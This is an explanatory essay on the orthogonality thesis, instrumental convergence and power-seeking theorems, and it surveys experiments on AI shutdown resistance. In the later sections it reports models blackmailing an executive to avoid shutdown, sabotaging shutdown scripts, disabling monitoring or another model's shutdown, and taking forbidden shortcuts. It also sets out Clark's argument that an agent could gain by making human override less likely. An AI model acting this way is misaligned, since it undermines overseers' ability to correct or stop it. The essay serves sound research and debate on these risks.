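People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a weak version, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in some environment, from a strong version, in which nearly every pairing can exist in any environment. They accept only the weak version, because an agent surrounded by powerful rivals might have to change its goals to win their trust. Yudkowsky also distinguishes weak and strong forms,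 but his strong form is about the difficulty of the agent's thinking.

| Claim | Position taken | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly any final goal can go with high intelligence in some possible agent | Bostrom and Yudkowsky assert it | A large class of feasible goals that no intelligent agent could have |
| Nearly any pairing can exist in every environment | Miller and colleagues reject it | An environment that forces agents to change their goals |
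| If people could build superintelligence, its goals would face very little constraint | Armstrong defends it | A large class of goals that no method of construction could produce |
| A goal adds no difficulty beyond its own calculations | Yudkowsky asserts it | Agents that plan worse because they want the goal for its own sake |
| An agent's intelligence is no guide at all to its goals | *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against it | Any reliable correlation between the two |

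### The charge of two meanings

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the thesis is true when "intelligence" has its narrow meaning, but they deny that the thesis can then support the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction. In their reconstruction, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

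Müller and Cannon argue that when people imagine a machine escaping human control, they imagine general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one already has. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then look for a single meaning of "intelligence" that would make both premises true. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a machine that surpassed people in every respect could presumably do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, it becomes doubtful that humans would lose control. Go programs are already superhuman, but they threaten nobody because they evaluate only positions on the board. To become dangerous,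 a program would need reasoning that extended beyond the game, for example to the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that a dangerous machine would have to think like the general, and they see no reason why it would not then examine its own goals as well. People who worry about AI suppose that an improved Go program might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that it might think some things are more important than winning at Go. This distinction seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

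Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, and that he can hardly think of any kind of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He also distinguishes two senses in which a thought might be "accessible" to an agent, which are that the agent can consider it and that the agent would agree with it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, since people can, but it wouldn't necessarily agree. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. But if a Go program's utility consists only of games won, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is also false by the program's standard, as long as the number of wins stays the same.

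Müller and Cannon might say that "negative utility" should have an objective meaning. Häggström tries replacing it with the factual claim that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments. The program could see that this was true and carry on, because it doesn't care about the commandments. A historian of religion who isn't a believer can know the rules of a fast better than most of the faithful without keeping it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, similarly argues that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them.

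The example of the general also supports Müller and Cannon's argument less than they suppose. She gives up a battle to win the war, so her wider view still serves a goal she hasn't questioned. Some real generals have come to doubt the war itself, so a mind of this kind can question its larger goals. But the thesis only requires that some possible minds would not.

Häggström concedes that his defence would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to obey them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but can't rule it out. He also admits that part of his reasoning is circular, because it assumes that stable final goals such as maximizing paperclips are possible.

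### Whether intelligence needs values

Dung argues that a successful objection to the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent must have particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks the evidence from reinforcement learning mostly counts against this, since developers can train a system to do well on more or less any reward function. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles. But a reward function isn't necessarily the system's goal, and Dung leaves it open whether training on just any reward function could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

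*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) offers an objection of the kind Dung has in mind. Heylighen argues that knowledge and values evolved together in animals because both served survival. A bitter taste, for example, is unpleasant and also predicts that the food may be poisonous. Animals' senses pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background, so animals don't first build a neutral picture of the world and then decide what matters in it.

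Heylighen thinks any intelligence that deals with the real world needs a filter like this, because it can't examine every possibility. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of finding what is relevant without checking everything, and Heylighen argues that values solve it by directing attention.

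In his view, language models get their filter from human writing, which contains human values as well as knowledge. He thinks a language model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using human bodies as raw material, because almost nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. If a developer forced a system to judge everything by the number of paperclips, it would lose the filter and face the frame problem again. It would have to list every obstacle, from hurricanes to burrowing rodents, and every way of dealing with each one. It would also have to consider the problems each solution might create, such as rust if it replaced wood with metal to stop termites.

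Part of this argument is only about which minds are likely to exist. The way animals evolved and the way language models learn may be good reasons to expect real AI systems to acquire human values along with human knowledge, but other possible minds could come to exist in other ways.

The claim about the frame problem is stronger. If no agent with one rigid goal could cope with the real world, then paperclip maximizers and a very large class of similar agents would be physically impossible. That would refute even the weak thesis for any agent that could run, though not for abstract agents like AIXI. Heylighen isn't consistent about the strength of his claim. He says the search would be physically impossible to complete, but concludes only that such a system would be "astronomically unlikely" to gain the powers people fear.

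By his numbers, no agent can search through every possibility, whether it wants to cure malaria or make paperclips. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ games. They estimate which positions will help them win. These estimates are values in the sense that they direct attention, but they come from the goal of winning and contain no concern for anyone's welfare. A paperclip maximizer would need estimates of what matters for making paperclips. Like an ordinary paperclip company, it wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles.

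Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world and that shortcuts which work there don't carry over to politics or the weather. An agent may need very broad experience to learn what is relevant in those areas, and human writing is the richest record of such experience. But Armstrong's combined system suggests that an agent could use this record without adopting human values. A program with the goal of making paperclips could query a language model about the likely effects of its plans, then choose between them by its own standard. It would be using what the model had learned about relevance, but not the model's values. The model might leave out plans that its training made implausible, which could make the paperclip maximizer somewhat less capable but wouldn't make it impossible.

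Heylighen's argument is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's strong form. If the best filters for the real world worked only in minds that shared some human concerns, an agent without those concerns would plan worse than one with them, and wanting paperclips for their own sake would therefore be a handicap. Heylighen doesn't show that this is so, but experiments on how learning works could provide evidence either way.

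### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply how probable any goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that readers often mistakenly infer from the claim that a superintelligence could have nearly any goal that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. This is like concluding that height and occupation are unrelated because someone six feet eight inches tall could work as a jockey. Because only a tiny part of the space of goals is compatible with human survival, these readers then conclude that disaster is almost certain.

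The post describes two small polls about what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and a comment posted under the second poll may have influenced later answers, so the polls are weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

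Even if every pairing of intelligence and goals is possible, the two could be strongly related in practice. Nearly all developers want AI that people can live with, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that building it might be about as easy as building any other kind. Minds with alien goals might also be possible but so hard to create from scratch that people would copy evolved minds instead. The relationship could equally be unwelcome. Bostrom remarks that simple goals would be easier to give an AI than human-like values, which implies that simple goals are more likely.

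The thesis doesn't imply that any goal is easy to instil either. Yudkowsky draws two practical lessons from it: a nice AI can be built, and if people try and fail, the AI won't decide to be nice on its own. Neither lesson indicates how often they would fail. Armstrong expects the teams that build the first such systems to aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. They might miss it, or hit it exactly and only later realize that it wasn't what they wanted.

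## Instrumental convergence: what agents with different goals would have in common

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, thought that much of a superintelligence's behaviour would be predictable even if it could have nearly any final goal, because agents with different goals would need many of the same things. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

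Omohundro's opening example is a robot that plays chess. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his warning that without special precautions the robot "will resist being turned off", make copies of itself and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off and more computing power would help it win more of them.

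Omohundro argues from economics rather than psychology. A system can pursue its goal better if it improves itself. To tell whether a change is an improvement, it needs to know exactly what it wants, so it will tend to clarify its goals, express them as a utility function and choose between options as economists' rational agents do. It will then protect this function from modification, and protect whatever it uses to measure success from corruption. For example, a chess robot that could record imaginary wins might stop playing, so while it still wants real wins, it has a reason to prevent such false entries. The system will also protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

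Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and might overcome by willpower. He instead called some instrumental values "convergent", meaning that they are useful for a wide range of final goals. This wording allows for exceptions, and Bostrom describes quite a few.

### Bostrom's five convergent values

The first value is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. This reason disappears if the agent has already achieved its goal or if the goal concerns only the present moment. Software that can copy itself also has little reason to protect one running copy if an identical copy will carry on the same work.

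Goal-content integrity means keeping one's current final goals. If someone changed a paperclip maximizer into a staple maximizer, there would be fewer paperclips, so a machine that still wants paperclips has a reason to prevent the change. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival for software agents. A paperclip maximizer should prefer being deleted and replaced by another paperclip maximizer to a long life making staples. He allows exceptions here too, for example when an agent changes its goals so that others will trust it.

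Cognitive enhancement covers better reasoning and more information. Suppose a paperclip maker must order wire from one of two suppliers. One will deliver enough for 100 paperclips and the other will deliver nothing, but the agent can't tell which. Guessing would yield 50 paperclips on average and finding out first would yield 100, so the information is worth 50 paperclips. It would be worth nothing if the agent would use the same supplier whatever it learned.

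Intelligence and information also have drawbacks. An agent with access to reliable experts may not need much knowledge of its own, and some agents may have goals that require ignorance. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He also discusses agents whose beliefs violate the rules of probability, which a bookmaker could exploit by offering bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. If such an agent never meets bookmakers, it may have no reason to correct its beliefs.

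Bales and colleagues also report Salib's objection that an AI might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, in which case self-improvement would endanger its current goals. Bostrom expects self-improvement to matter most to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it could then shape the future as it liked.

Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it wants. Faster algorithms would help almost any software agent, and better engineering would help almost any agent that builds things. But whether a technology is better depends on the agent's goals. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, yet the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms threatened their livelihoods. Even a superintelligence with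 no rivals might avoid a technology if it would require too many resources to develop, conflict with one of the agent's final goals, or risk destabilizing the agent itself.

Bostrom's last category is resource acquisition. An agent with mature technology could use matter, energy and time to pursue almost any goal. He argues that this applies even to an agent that cares only about its home planet, because it could use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet or to calculate how best to run it. If a spacecraft could build copies of itself from material it found on the way, the agent could collect resources from many stars by launching just one.

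A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might use more resources to check that it had counted correctly. Suppose it values success at 1 and failure at 0, and is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. An inspection that raised its confidence to 99.99% would add 0.0009 to its expected utility, and a second that raised it to 99.999% would add 0.00009. If inspections had no downside, it would keep inspecting forever, but if each one also lowered its expected utility by 0.0005, it would inspect once and stop. So the claim that even this agent would want unlimited resources assumes that it has no better use for them and no reason to save them.

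Bostrom also says that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if they can't easily acquire and use them, and may have no opportunity to if equally powerful competitors have already taken what is available. Present AI systems, for example, have no easy way to collect the energy of stars.

Bales and colleagues point out that the thesis could be right about some of the five values and wrong about others. They also mention a more general objection from Goertzel, who suspects that the thesis seems plausible because people imagine how they would behave in the machine's place. That is a good reason to be careful with examples like the chess robot, but the calculation about wire suppliers doesn't depend on human psychology.

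### Two goals with the same first step

Suppose two AI agents each control one server for 100 weeks. The first wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and its server can calculate a trillion a week. The second is looking for a malaria drug, and its server can test 10,000 compounds a week in simulation.

Both could start work immediately. Each could also rent out its server for 20 weeks, buy a second one with the money, and use two servers for the remaining 80 weeks. Or each could seize a server from a hospital, which would take one week.

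| Plan | Server-weeks of work | Digits of pi | Compounds tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start immediately | 100 | 100 trillion | 1 million |
| Earn a second server | 160 | 160 trillion | 1.6 million |
| Seize the hospital's server | 198 | 198 trillion | 1.98 million |

Both agents do better by earning a second server before they start, though one cares about mathematics and the other about medicine. Someone who knew nothing about their goals could have predicted this step, but the prediction depends on how much time the agents have. With only 40 weeks, earning a second server would give each agent two servers for 20 weeks, which is no better than one server for 40. With less time than that, both agents should start immediately.

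Both agents also have a reason to avoid being shut down. If the operator planned to switch everything off after 50 weeks, the plan to earn a second server would yield only 60 server-weeks of work instead of 160.

The two agents may respond differently to the third plan. The pi agent has no reason to care what happens to the hospital, so it prefers 198 server-weeks to 160. If the other agent wants a malaria drug because it wants people to be healthy, the harm to patients counts against the plan, and the agent may refuse. If it cares only about the number of compounds tested, it will behave like the pi agent.

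Once they have their servers, the two agents will need different things, such as better multiplication algorithms for one and data on parasites for the other. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models, cites an earlier argument that such divergence is also natural.

### From useful to catastrophic

The step from "this would help" to "the agent would do it" is the subject of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

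- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

In stating the thesis, Bostrom makes the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

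In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival. Staying switched on might help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with its goals as a whole. A catastrophe would also defeat many final goals, including any that involve human welfare. An argument that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to catastrophe therefore needs premises about what their goals are and how much weight each has.

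Defenders of the third claim often rely on what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. They argue that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals people didn't intend or wouldn't want, and that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad thinks the first premise is plausible only if misalignment can be slight. An agent that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten humanity.

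The misalignment would have to be extreme to support the second premise. An agent might care far too little about disempowering people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, or some other goal might outweigh its concern for people, which he calls rapid swamping. Suppose an agent assigns a value of −1,000 to disempowering humanity and +1 to each star whose energy it collects. Ten stars wouldn't outweigh disempowering humanity, but the Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion, which would. If the total value it placed on stars levelled off at 500, however, no number of stars would be enough.

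People who expect extreme misalignment often cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad replies that a superintelligence wouldn't need to receive its goals as crude instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give people tumours to find a cure faster, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. Simple game-playing programs have learned badly mistaken goals, but he argues that systems with much broader training are less likely to do so.

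GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because an agent can understand a moral objection without caring about it. Thorstad, though, concludes only that people who think superintelligences would pursue their goals to catastrophic ends haven't given a strong enough argument for that view. He doesn't claim to have proved that superintelligences would be safe.

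### The case for expecting catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend something close to Thorstad's third claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the book's online supplement, compares AIs to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants anything from a hundred to ten million strange things, and keeping today's people alive, happy and free isn't the best way to get any of them. If some of these preferences are open-ended, more resources will always help, so it would rather not share the universe. People are a particular problem because they could build a second superintelligence that would compete with the first. The first can't control when this might happen, so it has a reason to act soon. It would also prefer plans that are likely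 to work, which favours quick plans and plans that depend as little as possible on other agents' decisions.

This answers the bank-robbery example. Thorstad has scruples because some of his goals concern other people. If none of an agent's goals concern people, it has no such scruples, and having ten million goals wouldn't make it any safer. A record of good behaviour wouldn't show that an agent is safe either. Bostrom points out that an agent might cooperate with people while that served its goal, then turn on them when something else served it better.

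Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people. They expect that it won't, because they think current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. If they are right, instrumental convergence explains why an indifferent superintelligence would be so dangerous. But it gives no reason to expect indifference, and Thorstad objects mainly to the premise that a superintelligence would be indifferent.

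Clark argues that even a benevolent goal might give an agent a reason to weaken human control. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if people leave it alone and 20 if they override it, and it thinks the chance of an override is 10%. Its expected achievement is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, which is 8 units less than if people couldn't override it. An agent that wants people to flourish can't achieve its goal by killing them, but it might still gain by making an override less likely, for example by becoming indispensable, which needn't hurt anyone.

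The agent in this example is certain that its goal is right and that it won't make mistakes. If it thought people might have good reasons to override it, it could benefit from preserving their authority to do so. Even without such doubts, it would act only if it gained more than it lost by acting, and the gain here is at most 8 units. Clark accepts that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

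### Blackmail in a simulated company

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems act on such incentives. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that each model worked on an ordinary business task in a simulated company and could read fictional emails. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and that he was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

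Most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some tests. Telling them not to reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful options, and it hadn't seen models behave this way in real use. But Claude was more likely to attempt blackmail when it reasoned that the situation was real, so artificial tests might understate the problem.

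*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 16-model study of shutdown in crisis scenarios and identifies two problems with interpreting it. Models sometimes justified their actions by their value to the organization rather than by any interest of their own. Also, because harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, a model might have treated the scenario as a problem with one solution.

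Chin reports that in May 2026 Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI. More recent Claude models score at or near zero. Chin suspects that the underlying motive will reappear in other forms, because Anthropic found other misconduct in later tests. But that misconduct included helping a user commit fraud, which may have nothing to do with self-preservation.

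### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In the first trials, which Chin describes, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

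Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not instructed to comply. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Thorstad says the strictest instruction, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* says stricter prompting raised it from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied the wording and position of its instructions, so the figures may come from different versions of the test. Either way, Grok 4's behaviour depended heavily on details that should matter little to an agent firmly attached to its own survival.

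Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated the cause in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. It did so in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team warned the model that it must allow the shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they then told it clearly that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, it complied every time.

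It also complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. All three models also always complied in a control where the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. Even with no failures in a thousand runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 0.3%, and the team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

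The models' reasoning suggests another explanation for the original result. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. The share was 89% among the noncompliant runs that followed an explicit warning. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does, although they don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

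A commenter on their post objected that instrumental convergence never required a survival drive, and that a model reasoning that it should avoid shutdown to finish its maths fits the theory. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing this narrow kind of convergence, which lasts only as long as an assigned task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation. He considers the narrow kind much easier to manage if people can assign a model its goals and add limits that it will obey.

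The commenter is right about the theory. Even the control fits it, because an agent that has finished its task no longer has an instrumental reason to stay on. But the experiment gives little evidence of a lasting goal, as the investigator says. The models complied fully once the instructions were clearer, which suggests that they gave higher priority to following instructions than to finishing the maths.

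Another commenter cited a control condition from Anthropic's blackmail study. The models had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same goals, yet most resorted to blackmail. Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain this, since a replacement with the same goals and better performance should serve those goals at least as well. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the replacement's goals, which would give them an instrumental reason to resist. Others simply wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

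### Tests of newer models

Researchers designed the 2026 tests to separate these explanations. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget without approval. They varied the conditions one at a time and recorded what each model did over 1,680 runs in total.

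Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The conditions made a considerable difference, as these rates show (some are calculated from the reported differences):

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut | 1.9% |
| Rules forbid it and success is critical | 1.9% |
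| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules permit it and it is useful | 8.1% |
| Rules permit it but it is useless | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid it and the official procedure can't succeed | 17.6% |

Models took the shortcut much more often when it was useful, and especially when nothing else would work. Dramatic language about the stakes had almost no effect. One would expect this pattern if models were choosing means to their assigned ends, so it supports a modest version of Thorstad's second claim. However, some of the shortcuts didn't involve survival or resources, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Even when the official procedure couldn't succeed, models didn't take the shortcut in most runs. In one such run, GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished.

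Stressing a goal also changed how older models behaved. Chin describes tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs when its goal was strongly worded, and in below 1% when it wasn't. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts didn't stress the goal's importance, and that businesses hardly ever write prompts that stress it.

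Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz got a very different result in tests that one of them, Dawn Song, said didn't stress goals at all. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations. Instrumental convergence wouldn't predict this if the other model's survival didn't help with Gemini's task. Gemini may instead have learned from human writing how people treat their friends. If so, any resistance to its own shutdown might also be learned from human writing.

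A more indirect test looks for inconsistent judgement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model decides whether a new AI system should replace an old one, sometimes playing the old system and sometimes the new one. *Existential Indifference* (2026) explains that the test detects bias when a model invents drawbacks to switching while playing the old system but dismisses equivalent drawbacks while playing the new one. The test doesn't need a dramatic threat, but a model could also be playing the part it thinks the researchers have given it.

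These tests mostly concern an immediate choice in a single task. There is much less evidence on whether models would hide their abilities, accumulate resources or take precautions long before anyone threatened to shut them down. Such behavior would matter more if the models had lasting goals.

AI agents can take drastic actions for reasons other than survival. For example, if agents broke into another organization's computers during a test, mainly to find out how the test was scored, Bostrom's point about the instrumental value of information would explain their motive better than a drive to survive would.

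## Mathematical results on power-seeking

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents would seek power under most possible goals. Their proofs differ in detail, but much of the reasoning resembles a simple count.

Suppose a robot can press a red button, which leads to a single outcome, or a green button, which lets it choose among k other outcomes. We know nothing about what it wants, so we treat every ranking of the k + 1 outcomes as equally likely. Each outcome then has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the robot's favourite. The robot presses red only if the red outcome is its favourite, so it presses green with probability k/(k + 1). That is 1/2 when green offers one outcome, 3/4 when it offers three and 99/100 when it offers ninety-nine.

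The robot presses green because the outcome it wants is probably there, so it doesn't need to like having choices. But the calculation assumes that pressing green has no penalty and that all the orderings are equally likely. If developers had reliably trained the robot to prefer the red outcome, it would press red however many outcomes green offered.

### States, rewards and power

The best-known theorems cover agents that make a long series of choices. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from reinforcement learning called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns every state a number, which the agent receives as reward for each step it spends there.

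Rewards count for less the later they arrive. With a discount rate of γ, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 after ten steps is worth about 0.35 now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

Thorstad describes their main example as two rooms. From the starting point, the agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut itself down. It can't come back from either room or leave the shutdown state. Beyond its entrance, the left room has two states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but after each visit to L2 it has to go back to L1. The right room has R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

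Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their formal measure in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy collects starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front converts the total into something like an average per step, because the total tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

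Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. From R1, the agent can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so R1's POWER is 2/3. L1's POWER is between these, about 0.59 when γ = 0.9, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step.

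V* assumes that the agent knows the best policy, which can give odd results. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In one example, five final states are available, but the agent hasn't discovered how to reach two of them. With random rewards, its power is 3/4, the average of the largest of three random numbers. Once it discovers how to reach the other two, its power rises to 5/6, so an agent can gain power just by learning.

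### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on the distribution from which the rewards are drawn. If an agent is certain to be rewarded for being shut down and for nothing else, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its relabellings, which are the functions made by rearranging the same rewards among the states.

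POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) means that, in every such family of relabellings, at least as many members give more POWER to s as give more to s′. The same test applies to probability distributions over reward functions.

The theorems also need a precise definition of when one state offers more options than another. Each policy produces a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted, and F(s) is the set of all such records starting from s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns F(s′) into part of F(s). If we swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, everything the agent can do from L1 becomes something it can do from R1. The reverse is false, because the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

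In slightly simplified form, two of the main results are:

- A state that offers more options tends to give the agent more POWER. Whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), it follows that POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ), whatever the discount rate.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. Suppose that what the agent can do after a contains a copy of what it can do after a′, and that it can reach the states beyond each action only by taking that action. Then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

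The proofs pair up reward functions. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in L1 and L2, and nothing elsewhere, goes left. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, it goes right. Every reward function that favours the left room has its own partner that favours the right room, so the functions that favour the left room can never outnumber those that favour the right.

Going right is also optimal for some additional reward functions. Suppose L2 gives a reward of 1, R2 gives 0.9 and the other states give 0. A patient agent goes right, because it can collect 0.9 at every step there but would collect 1 only every other step on the left. If we swap the two rewards, it still goes right.

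Turner and colleagues analyze shutdown using a result about agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent does not stay forever in a given state if it has others to stay in. It may still pass through that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room and then move on. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown completely.

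The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Staying alive lets the player reach thousands of situations that it couldn't reach after dying. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues show by example that the definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents will seek it. An agent can move to a position from which it can reach three final states, or to one from which it can reach only two of those three. With random rewards, the first position has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. Yet moving to the second position is optimal with probability 2/3, because that is how often the best final state can be reached from either position, and going through the first is then a detour.

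The theorems assume an agent that acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. Real tasks and trained systems rarely fit these assumptions, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalize. They also conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They state that they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

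### Later theorems

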